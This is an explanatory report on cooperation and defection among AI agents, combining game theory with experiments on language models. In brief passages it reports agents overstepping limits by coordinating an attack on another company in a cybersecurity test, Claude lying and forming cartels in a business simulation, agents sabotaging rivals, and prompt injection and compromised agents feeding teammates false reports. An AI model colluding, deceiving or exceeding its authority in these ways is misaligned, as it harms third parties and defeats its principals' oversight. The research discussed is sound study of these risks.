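# Cooperation and Defection Between AI Systems in Conflict

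## What cooperation and defection mean between AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Groups of such agents are still fairly rare, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes some that already trade million-dollar assets or recommend actions to commanders in battle. As their number grows, agents will more often meet other agents that work for somebody else. Researchers who study cooperation and defection want to know when such agents work together and how attacks or rivalry affect the arrangement. Most of the concepts come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

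The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with a standard illustration, the Battle of Delium, which Socrates recalls in two of Plato's dialogues (the game-theoretic reading is probably anachronistic). A soldier waiting in line for the enemy considers whether to stay. If the line is going to hold, his presence is unlikely to make the difference, and he risks death for nothing by staying. If the line is going to break, staying is even more dangerous. Either way he does better to run. Every other soldier can reason the same way, so the line breaks before the enemy moves. Bravery only partly solves the problem. A brave soldier would rather stand and win than run, but he has no reason to die alone, so he too leaves once he expects the others to leave. Four AI agents would face the same problem if each one's score depended partly on its own survival.

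In most of the research, the agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, with memory and tools attached. Its *principal* is the person, organisation or state it acts for. An agent *cooperates* when it takes the action that serves the group if the others take it too. It *defects* when it takes the action that gains or protects something for itself at the group's expense. Both words describe actions, so an observer can apply them without deciding whether a language model wants anything. They are also relative to a group, so the same act can be cooperation with fellow agents and defection from the agent's principal.

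### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The ordinary soldier, who does better by running no matter what the others do, is in a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom gets a better deal by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs, which are numbers that rank how good an outcome is for a player. They are the temptation T for defecting alone, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection and the "sucker" payoff S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. The usual numbers, which the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* also uses, are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

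| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so defection is strictly dominant for A, and the same holds for B. A does not need to predict what B will do or know B's payoffs. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

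Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. If one agent switches from mutual defection to cooperation, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome can still be bad for every player.

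The brave soldier is in a different game, the stag hunt. Hunters who all go after the stag eat well, while a hunter who goes after a hare eats a little whatever the others do. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used a version for four language models with these payoffs for each agent:

| Agent's own choice | All three others hunt stag | At least one other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
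| **Hunt stag** | 10 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

All four agents hunting stag is an equilibrium, because each gets 10 and an agent that switches to hare gets only 3. All four hunting hare is also an equilibrium, though each gets only 3, because an agent that switches to stag alone gets 0. If agents don't randomise, there are no other equilibria, since every stag hunter in a divided group gets 0 and would get 3 by switching to hare. Hunting hare is therefore a defensive form of defection. It always yields less than successful cooperation, so an agent has reason to choose it only if it doubts that the others will all hunt stag.

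*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) gives the general form of the stag hunt, in which the hunt succeeds if the number of agents who join reaches a threshold. Successful stag hunters must get the most, followed by hare hunters, then failed stag hunters. El Mir and colleagues set the threshold at the whole group, which is the harshest possible setting because a single defector ruins the hunt for everyone else.

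Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the incentive to defect, because an agent that will meet its partner again can later lose what it gains by defecting now. The mathematician John Nash noted this in the 1950s, in comments on an experiment in which two people had played the game a hundred times. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, each player does better by defecting in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. If there is always a chance of another round, the players can sustain cooperation by each cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round, as long as later rounds matter enough to them.

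*Cheap talk* means messages that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. It should have no effect in a single prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that believes its partner's promise does best by breaking its own and taking 5 instead of 3. But in a stag hunt, an agent whose promise the others believe does best by keeping it. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports that cooperation in a four-player stag hunt rose from 0% to 96.7% when four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) could each broadcast a single word before each choice.

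The same study then let agents talk in a public goods game, where they pay tokens into a pot that the experimenters multiply, and can pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4.0, talk raised contributions to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480 tokens. If four agents share the pot equally, as is usual in this game, each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor at the lower multiplier and a whole token at the higher one. Talk would then have helped most when contributing had no net cost to the contributor.

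### Four failures that look alike from outside

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a simulation in which four defenders, each run by the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, protect a region against two or four intruders. If an intruder gets through such a defence, the breach alone does not show which of several different things went wrong.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to act together even though the agents want the same outcome. For example, two defenders might chase the same intruder and leave another one free. When each defender picked its own best task, intruders breached the region in 29% of episodes. When the defenders bid for tasks in an auction, the rate was 15%. Having one defender's model assign tasks to all four did not help, and the rate was 32%.

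None of those breaches involved defection, and none could have, because the drones serve one commander and share one payoff, which depends on whether the region holds. They can still duplicate each other's work or act on stale reports, but a drone that hung back to save itself would gain nothing, since its survival counts only through what it does for the defence. A prisoner's dilemma requires separate payoffs, which the drones would have if their designers scored each one on its own survival, or if they belonged to two allied states that each hoped the other would bear the losses. A drone that withdrew while the rest held would then be committing *defection against its fellow agents*.

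All four drones might also agree among themselves to disobey orders and stay out of danger. They would be cooperating fully with one another while *defecting from the principal*. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a real case from a 2026 cybersecurity test, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so.

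The last possibility is *capture by an adversary*, who takes control of an agent or of what it reads. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that attackers may trick agents into revealing sensitive information through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent processes), or use the traffic between agents to spread viruses and disinformation. Ullah and colleagues included a mild form of capture, in which one compromised defender reported false positions to its teammates. A captured agent can look exactly like a defector to its teammates. Computer scientists therefore call a group member that may behave arbitrarily, whatever the cause, a *Byzantine agent*. El Mir and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an agent that announces "stag" and then hunts hare.

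The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with identical preferences who can communicate may coordinate by having one announce its plan and the rest follow it, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. But if the leader has defected or is controlled by an attacker, the same procedure lets it direct the whole group.

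### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. In *miscoordination*, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same objective. In *conflict*, agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as when firms that ought to compete on price cooperate instead. They leave out purely opposed objectives, where one side can gain only what the other loses, so the agents have nothing to cooperate about.

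Their test for a shared objective is strict. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win are rivals with symmetric objectives, while two agents on a team that wins or loses together have the same objective. Agents with the same objective can still fail if they follow different conventions, even when each convention is good on its own. In their own experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

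"Conflict" is broader here than in ordinary speech. It covers any outcome, among agents with mixed motives, that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone. This includes war, but also mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma (the 1, 1 cell), even if neither player bears the other any ill will. One cited example is GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

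German petrol stations have been cited as an example of collusion. Many of them adopted automatic pricing from 2017 onwards, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Software can learn that high prices are profitable without any developer intending it to.

The line between miscoordination and conflict is not always clear. A stag hunt is strictly a mixed-motive game, because a player who hunts hare alone eats while the others go hungry, but all the players prefer the same outcome, and miscoordination can occur where interests mostly coincide. Coding agents raise the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives agents separate requests from separate developers. When the two requests required incompatible edits to the same code, success fell from 62% in the benchmark's oracle condition to 16% for agents working in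 parallel (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8). The merged code typically satisfied only one developer, so the other could lose out without either agent defecting.

The taxonomy also does not exactly match the four failures above. Hammond and colleagues set aside the general problem of an agent departing from its principal's wishes, because it also arises with a single agent, but they count it as collusion when agents do this together. They treat capture as a security problem, and security is one of seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the taxonomy's three failures.

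They expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable. The prediction about miscoordination is plausible but has been slow to come true in programming. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents one feature each to build in the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, around 50% lower than the rate for one agent building both features. The later result with Opus 4.8 also shows a large gap, on different tasks.

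Anderson adds that fixing one failure can contribute to another. Training agents to work under an orchestrating agent should reduce miscoordination, but OpenAI believes this training helped make its agents defer to other agents in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic gave Claude business-related training that included resisting hostile agents, and found that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8.

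### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence comes from *matrix games* such as the two above. El Mir and colleagues ran 720 trials across six models, the four that Madmoun and Lahlou used plus GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Matrix games are the best place to look for causes because researchers can change one thing, such as who sees which message, and hold everything else fixed. But the payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. A model's choice to hunt hare shows how it responds to a described incentive, which may differ from how it acts with a real task at stake. Madmoun and Lahlou warn that their games have four players and perfect information, while real deployments have mixed incentives and hidden information. Most of these models date from 2024, several generations behind the systems of late 2026.

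*Strategy games* and simulations add time, territory and more possible actions. They can show how threats or alliances develop over many turns, as in a war game where language models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Their results depend on how the designers built the simulated world. Ullah and colleagues, for instance, paused their simulation whenever a model was composing an answer. A call took a median of two seconds but used a tenth of a second of simulated time, so the study cannot show how much harm slow deliberation would do in a real attack. Ullah and colleagues do not claim that their simulation represents a deployed counter-drone system.

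In *sandboxed computer systems*, agents work with real code and tools in an isolated environment. Examples include the coding benchmarks and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which agents with incompatible instructions for the same system fought each other. Such tests can show that a model is able to sabotage a rival and will do so under some instructions, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the experimenters chose the instructions.

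*Field reports* describe events outside any planned experiment, or experiments that went beyond their intended limits. They show that something can happen in practice, but they are weak evidence of why it happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the tests and used models with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. Anderson calls his explanations somewhat speculative partly for these reasons and partly because it was still unclear how much safety training the models had received.

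## How danger and short horizons weaken the incentive to cooperate

Repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if later rounds count enough. The *discount factor* δ (delta), a number from 0 to 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 when it is one round away and 2.43 when it is two rounds away.

### The threshold for cooperation

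Suppose that two agents both follow permanent retaliation, which means defecting for good once the partner has defected. An agent that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets T once and then P in every later round, because its partner never cooperates again. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

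R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the two agents can sustain cooperation if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ. An agent that expects its partner always to defect gains nothing by cooperating.

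Two agents in a conflict may not get a next round. One of them could be destroyed or shut down, or the link between them could fail. Let s be the probability that the relationship survives each round, and assume that it pays nothing after it ends. A payoff one round away then counts δs instead of δ, and the condition becomes δs ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With δ = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, s must be at least 0.56. If the conflict also raises T to 9, perhaps because a defector can seize what its partner leaves undefended, the threshold rises to 6/8 and s must be at least 0.83. (With T this high, the agents would do even better by taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 4.5 a round. Definitions of the repeated game usually exclude such payoffs for that reason.)

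A danger that makes two agents less likely to meet again weakens their incentive to cooperate, but one that makes mutual defection worse for them strengthens it. If P, the payoff for mutual defection, falls from 1 to −5, the threshold drops to 2/10, and cooperation survives with s as low as 0.22. The sucker payoff S does not appear in the condition because neither agent gets it while both keep to the strategy, but it still matters to an agent that isn't sure its partner will do so.

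### A known last round

If agents know which round is last, they have no incentive to cooperate in any round, however patient they are. They will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so cooperating in the second-to-last round gains them nothing later, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But this holds only if each agent is sure that its partner will reason the same way, and moderate doubt is enough to change the result. Suppose two rounds remain, the agents have cooperated so far, and one of them thinks that its partner might be playing *tit-for-tat* (cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move) but will otherwise defect in both rounds. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating once and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Against the defector, the same choices earn 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating in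 the second-to-last round is therefore better if the probability of tit-for-tat is above one in three. Agents with this much doubt could cooperate for most of a match and defect only near the end.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Under permanent retaliation, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder but still handles mistakes badly. If agent A defects by mistake, B retaliates in the next round while A, copying B's earlier move, cooperates. A then retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to lead to mutual defection, which lasts until another mistake restarts the alternating retaliation. Over a long match, the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation, so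 each agent averages 2.25 a round instead of 3. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't change the long-run average.

*Generous tit-for-tat* repairs this by forgiving some defections at random. The payoffs determine how much it should forgive. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2 immediately, but loses R − S = 3 in the next round if its partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), so a single defection brings no net gain only if g is at most one third. With g at one third, a feud that starts with a slip lasts three rounds on average, including the slip.

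Forgiveness also raises an exploiter's payoff. An agent that always defects gets 1 a round from tit-for-tat after the first round. From generous tit-for-tat it gets 5 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.33, while the forgiving partner averages 0.67. The exploiter would have earned 3 a round by cooperating, so an agent that cares only about its own total has no reason to exploit its partner, but an agent that wants to finish ahead of a rival does.

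Agents in danger can forgive less without encouraging defection, because the retaliation that deters a defector comes a round later and might never come. If the next round's payoffs are weighted by δs, the highest g that still deters defection is 1 − 2/(3δs). This limit is about 26% when δs is 0.9, 11% when δs is 0.75, and zero when δs is two thirds. When δs is below two thirds, even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter a single defection.

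### Language models and the length of the game

The theory predicts that agents should cooperate less as the chance of another round falls. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In six of them, two language models played against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation. After each phase, strategies that scored well got more copies in the population. The models' prompt included an instruction to maximise their total score and the probability that the match would end after each round. The models wrote a short rationale before every move, and the tournaments produced nearly 32,000 decisions.

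The only discounting in this design comes from the risk that the match ends, so the weight of the next round is the probability that there is one. The more advanced pair of models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Weight of the next round | Can permanent retaliation sustain cooperation? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Yes | 85.2% | 87.6% |
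| 25% | 0.75 | Yes | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | No | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini followed the theory closely. GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction and, as a result, was eliminated by the third phase of the 75% tournament, which ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a strategy that opens by defecting. One of GPT-4o-mini's rationales mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, but still favored cooperating to build trust in case it continued.

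Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning drives their choices, partly because Gemini's rationales referred to the time horizon more often than GPT-4o-mini's (about 95% against 76% of a coded sample). But a model could also write a rationale to fit a choice it would have made anyway. Each tournament ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance. The gap in the last row is too big to be chance, even though GPT-4o-mini made only 194 decisions before it died out.

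The models also differed in how often they forgave a partner that had just exploited them. In a tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, in which three language models met each other, a Bayesian algorithm and a random player, Gemini cooperated again after 9% of such defections, GPT-4o-mini after 47% and Claude 3 Haiku after 63%. The last two figures are far above 26%, the rate of forgiveness beyond which a partner gains by defecting at this horizon. Claude 3 Haiku still grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o-mini fell from four to three. Forgiveness hurts a player only if others exploit it, and all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves in this tournament.

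### What happens near a known end

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, told groups of three agents that they would play exactly ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent kept 10 units or put them into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally among the three. Even with the highest multiplier, an agent gets back only 9.67 of the 10 units it contributes, so game theory predicts no contributions in any round.

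Groups of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large instead started with 40–60% of agents contributing. Cooperation then declined, and by the last rounds most agents in each group were keeping their money. In the Mistral Large groups, almost all of them were doing so by round ten.

The decline looks like a deadline effect, but the design can't confirm this. Some of the decline came in the first three rounds, when agents could also have stopped paying because they had seen others keep their money. Comparing these groups with groups that did not know which round was last would separate the two explanations. The averages also come from only six to ten runs per model and condition.

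*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows the end-game pattern more clearly. Two Gemini Pro agents chose production levels in a shared market, where higher output by either lowered the price for both. In equilibrium each agent would produce 5 units, but the pair earns most if each produces 3.75. One agent began cutting its output in round 2, and by round 5 both had settled at 3.75. Under the paper's payoff formula, each then earns 28.1 a round, compared with 25 in equilibrium and 31.6 for an agent that defects against a cooperating partner. The threshold for permanent retaliation is therefore 0.53, close to that of the standard prisoner's dilemma.

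One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, as the known end approached, and played the selfish best response of 5.25 in round 10. Cooperation lasted several rounds and broke down only at the end, which is consistent with the calculation about a doubtful partner. In another run, the experimenters made the partner overproduce in round 6. The agent retaliated with 5 units, then returned to 3.75 when the partner cut its output to 2.5 in the following round. Yao and colleagues report only a few such runs. In a second game, their prompt explained the benefits of cooperation and recommended punishing exploiters, so those results show that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy when a prompt supplies it.

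Agents built on the same model can also all defect at the same time. Anthropic observed this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate. They settled on one strategy and then defected together, with a large loss in total reward. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model, instructions and context tend to do the same thing. Anthropic gives no payoffs, model name or number of runs, so its account is closer to an anecdote than a measurement.

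An agent defects to get the temptation payoff of 5, which it receives only if its partner cooperates. If two agents always make the same choice, neither can get 5, and they receive either 3 each or 1 each. On the standard view, this gives neither agent a reason to cooperate, because its choice does not cause its partner's. But it does mean that an agent's plan to defect just before its partner will fail if the two are identical.

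### Errors in populations of strategies

The best evidence on mistakes comes from a method that Willis and colleagues introduced in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). They asked a language model to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, rather than choose one move at a time, and then turned the strategies into computer programs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts.

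The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulation then started with four cooperative, four neutral and four aggressive agents. Higher-scoring agents were more likely to spread, and the simulation ran until all twelve agents shared one attitude. Without errors, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude for the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2–27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

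Zúñiga Bolívar then reversed each intended action with a probability of 10%. Aggressive takeovers became more common in all twelve combinations, ranging from 14% to 40%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt, they rose from 2% to 24%. An increase is expected under tit-for-tat, because errors interrupt the long stretches of mutual cooperation that cooperative strategies depend on. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents won 52–77% of runs with errors. This is close to the 67% expected by chance, so cooperators had lost most of the advantage they had without errors.

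These figures measure how well the models' strategies perform. They don't show which attitude a model would adopt on its own, because the experimenter assigned the attitudes. The study also used only one set of strategies per model and prompt. Its 500 simulation runs per condition measure chance variation in the simulated evolution, but a second set of strategies from the same model might do better or worse.

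### When everyone shares the danger

These experiments all vary the future of a relationship, while *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varies the danger. Six agents start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the agents keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all remaining units with probability p.

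If every agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is certain to keep the remaining 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is lower and by reaching the target exactly when p is higher. This kind of danger should strengthen cooperation because it makes joint failure worse. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1.

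The study used Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 3,950 games. In groups made up of copies of one model, all except Grok 4.20 paid close to 20 units at every level of risk above zero, and their payments changed by at most 0.2 units when the risk crossed 50%. At zero risk, when there was nothing to prevent, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four models paid about as much as they did at higher risks. A strong aversion to risk could explain why a model pays when the risk is low, but it can't explain why these four paid when there was no risk.

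The models reacted much more to their partners than to risk. When the experimenters gave them scripted partners that always paid a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok 4.20, and risk explained at most 5%. For an ideal player in the same games, risk would explain half of the variation.

Agents do not always defect at the end of a game for the reason that theory gives. Qwen3-235B agents typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. This resembles unravelling from a known end, but here the last payment was still worth making. If the other five agents pay their share, an agent that pays its last 2 units keeps 20 for certain, while one that skips has 22 and loses them with probability p. Skipping is the worse choice whenever p is above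 9%. Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B skipped as often when its payment was decisive as when it was unnecessary, so its behaviour depended on the round number rather than on what was at stake. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Skipping hurt the group but left the skipper ahead of its other members, since whoever pays less keeps more. This advantage matters a lot if agents copy whoever does best in their own group. In a simulation of such copying among six agents, Qwen3-235B became the most common model, and 47% of games reached the target at p = 0.9, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In populations of thirty, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the most common instead at moderate and high risk.

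Larger populations don't always favour cooperators. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis and colleagues later studied groups of up to hundreds of agents, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. When simulated users copied the agents that earned most, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off in all three games tested, including a collective-risk game. These results probably differ from the two-player ones because retaliation works poorly in large groups, where an agent that stops contributing to punish one free rider also punishes everyone else.

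Danger can also threaten agents individually. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) sets a survival threshold in its prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and experimenters can raise the risk of falling below it by lowering the amounts at stake. The models varied between cooperation and self-interest. The study used five random seeds per configuration, so it can detect only fairly large effects, and the paper warns against treating the models' choices as evidence of genuine moral reasoning.

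### Payoffs, wording and stated goals

Many models depart from the theory, possibly because of how the prompt is worded. The original instructions in the collective-risk game said that the group "must" reach the target to avoid a "disaster". Huynh and colleagues replaced such language with neutral terms, and payments hardly changed for most models. They then added a sentence saying that the agent's own final payoff was all that mattered to it. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. These two models' needless payments therefore seem to come less from moral language than from the lack of a clear objective.

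But stating the objective did not make most of the models respond to the level of danger. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units whether p was 0.1 or 0.9. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed its payment substantially, from 7.7 units at low risk to 20.1 at high risk. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating in matches that would probably end after one round, even though its prompt told it to maximise its score.

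Other changes of presentation have large effects even though the relative payoffs stay the same. In the ten-round public goods game, English prompts produced more cooperation than Vietnamese ones, by up to 29 percentage points when the prompt also gave the agents cooperative personalities. The same team multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10. This doesn't change the threshold, because the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor, yet GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Zúñiga Bolívar found that disguising the game as a scenario such as a trade negotiation raised the rate of aggressive takeovers among Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies from 24% to 65%, in error-free populations that began with eight aggressive agents out of twelve.

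Payoffs affected cooperation in some of these studies. Higher multipliers increased contributions to the public good for all three models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the horizon became short. Misunderstanding the payoffs does not fully explain why models sometimes fail to respond to them. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked which plan had the higher average payoff: paying a fair share every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk as they should. Yet in the game they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. The researchers raise the possibility that a question leads a model to calculate, while a request to act triggers a default such as an equal split, but their experiments do not test this.

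## What one deceptive member does to a group

In the stag hunt that El Mir and colleagues used, a single agent that hunts hare leaves every stag hunter with nothing, so partners' choices matter even more than in the collective-risk game. Each agent has to judge how likely the others are to cooperate, and one liar can make that judgement badly wrong.

### How much trust a stag hunt requires

Suppose that each of the other players hunts stag with probability q, independently of the rest. In a group of n players, all the others hunt stag with probability q^(n−1). Hunting stag then pays 10 · q^(n−1) on average, while hunting hare pays 3 for certain. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if

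10 · q^(n−1) ≥ 3, or q ≥ 0.3^(1/(n−1)).

The lowest such q is the *trust threshold*. It is 0.3 with two players, about 0.67 with four and 0.875 with ten. If every partner is 80% reliable, the hunt is worth 5.1 points to each member of a group of four but only 1.3 points in a group of ten.

The assumption of independence is often wrong for AI agents. If all the other players run on the same model and always make the same choice, the threshold is 0.3 in a group of any size. This might help explain why, in Madmoun and Lahlou's study, groups of four different models never hunted stag without communication, while groups made up of two pairs from the same model families did so 52.2% of the time.

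The threshold also depends on how many hunters the group needs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* gives the general calculation for a hunt that needs M of N players, in which an agent adds up the probabilities of the outcomes where at least M − 1 of the others hunt stag. If three hunters out of four are enough and the payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.36. If the agent also knows that one partner will hunt hare, both remaining partners have to cooperate and the threshold is 0.55. If the hunt needs all four and one partner is known to hunt hare, hunting stag isn't worthwhile however much the agent trusts the other two.

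### Agreement among Byzantine generals

Computer scientists have studied a related problem for decades. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The loyal generals need a procedure that leads them all to the same plan whatever the traitors do. The traitors represent faulty computer components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system.

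The problem reduces to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

If messages are unsigned, no procedure can meet both conditions when one of three generals is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander could be a traitor who sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

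Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two correct versions each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they make the same decision. In general, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues prove this by showing that a solution for 3f or fewer generals could be turned into one for three, with each of the three simulating up to f of the original generals.

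Signed messages remove this limit, provided that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his message without detection. A lieutenant can then no longer misreport a loyal commander's order. If a commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare them. Both lieutenants then have the same two orders and can apply the same rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. Three generals can therefore cope with one traitor, and the method extends to any number of traitors.

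A member can agree to a plan without intending to carry it out. Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals do whatever the procedure tells them. In the stag hunt, four players, one of them a deceiver, meet the 3f + 1 requirement, and everyone can see every message, so the group can easily agree to hunt stag. The deceiver supports the plan and then hunts hare. Signatures would not help, because nobody disputes who promised what. The procedures also do not ensure that a report is true. If a scout lies, as in an experiment by Anthropic, or a compromised defender reports false positions, as in the simulation by Ullah and colleagues, the procedures only ensure that all the loyal members work from the same false report.

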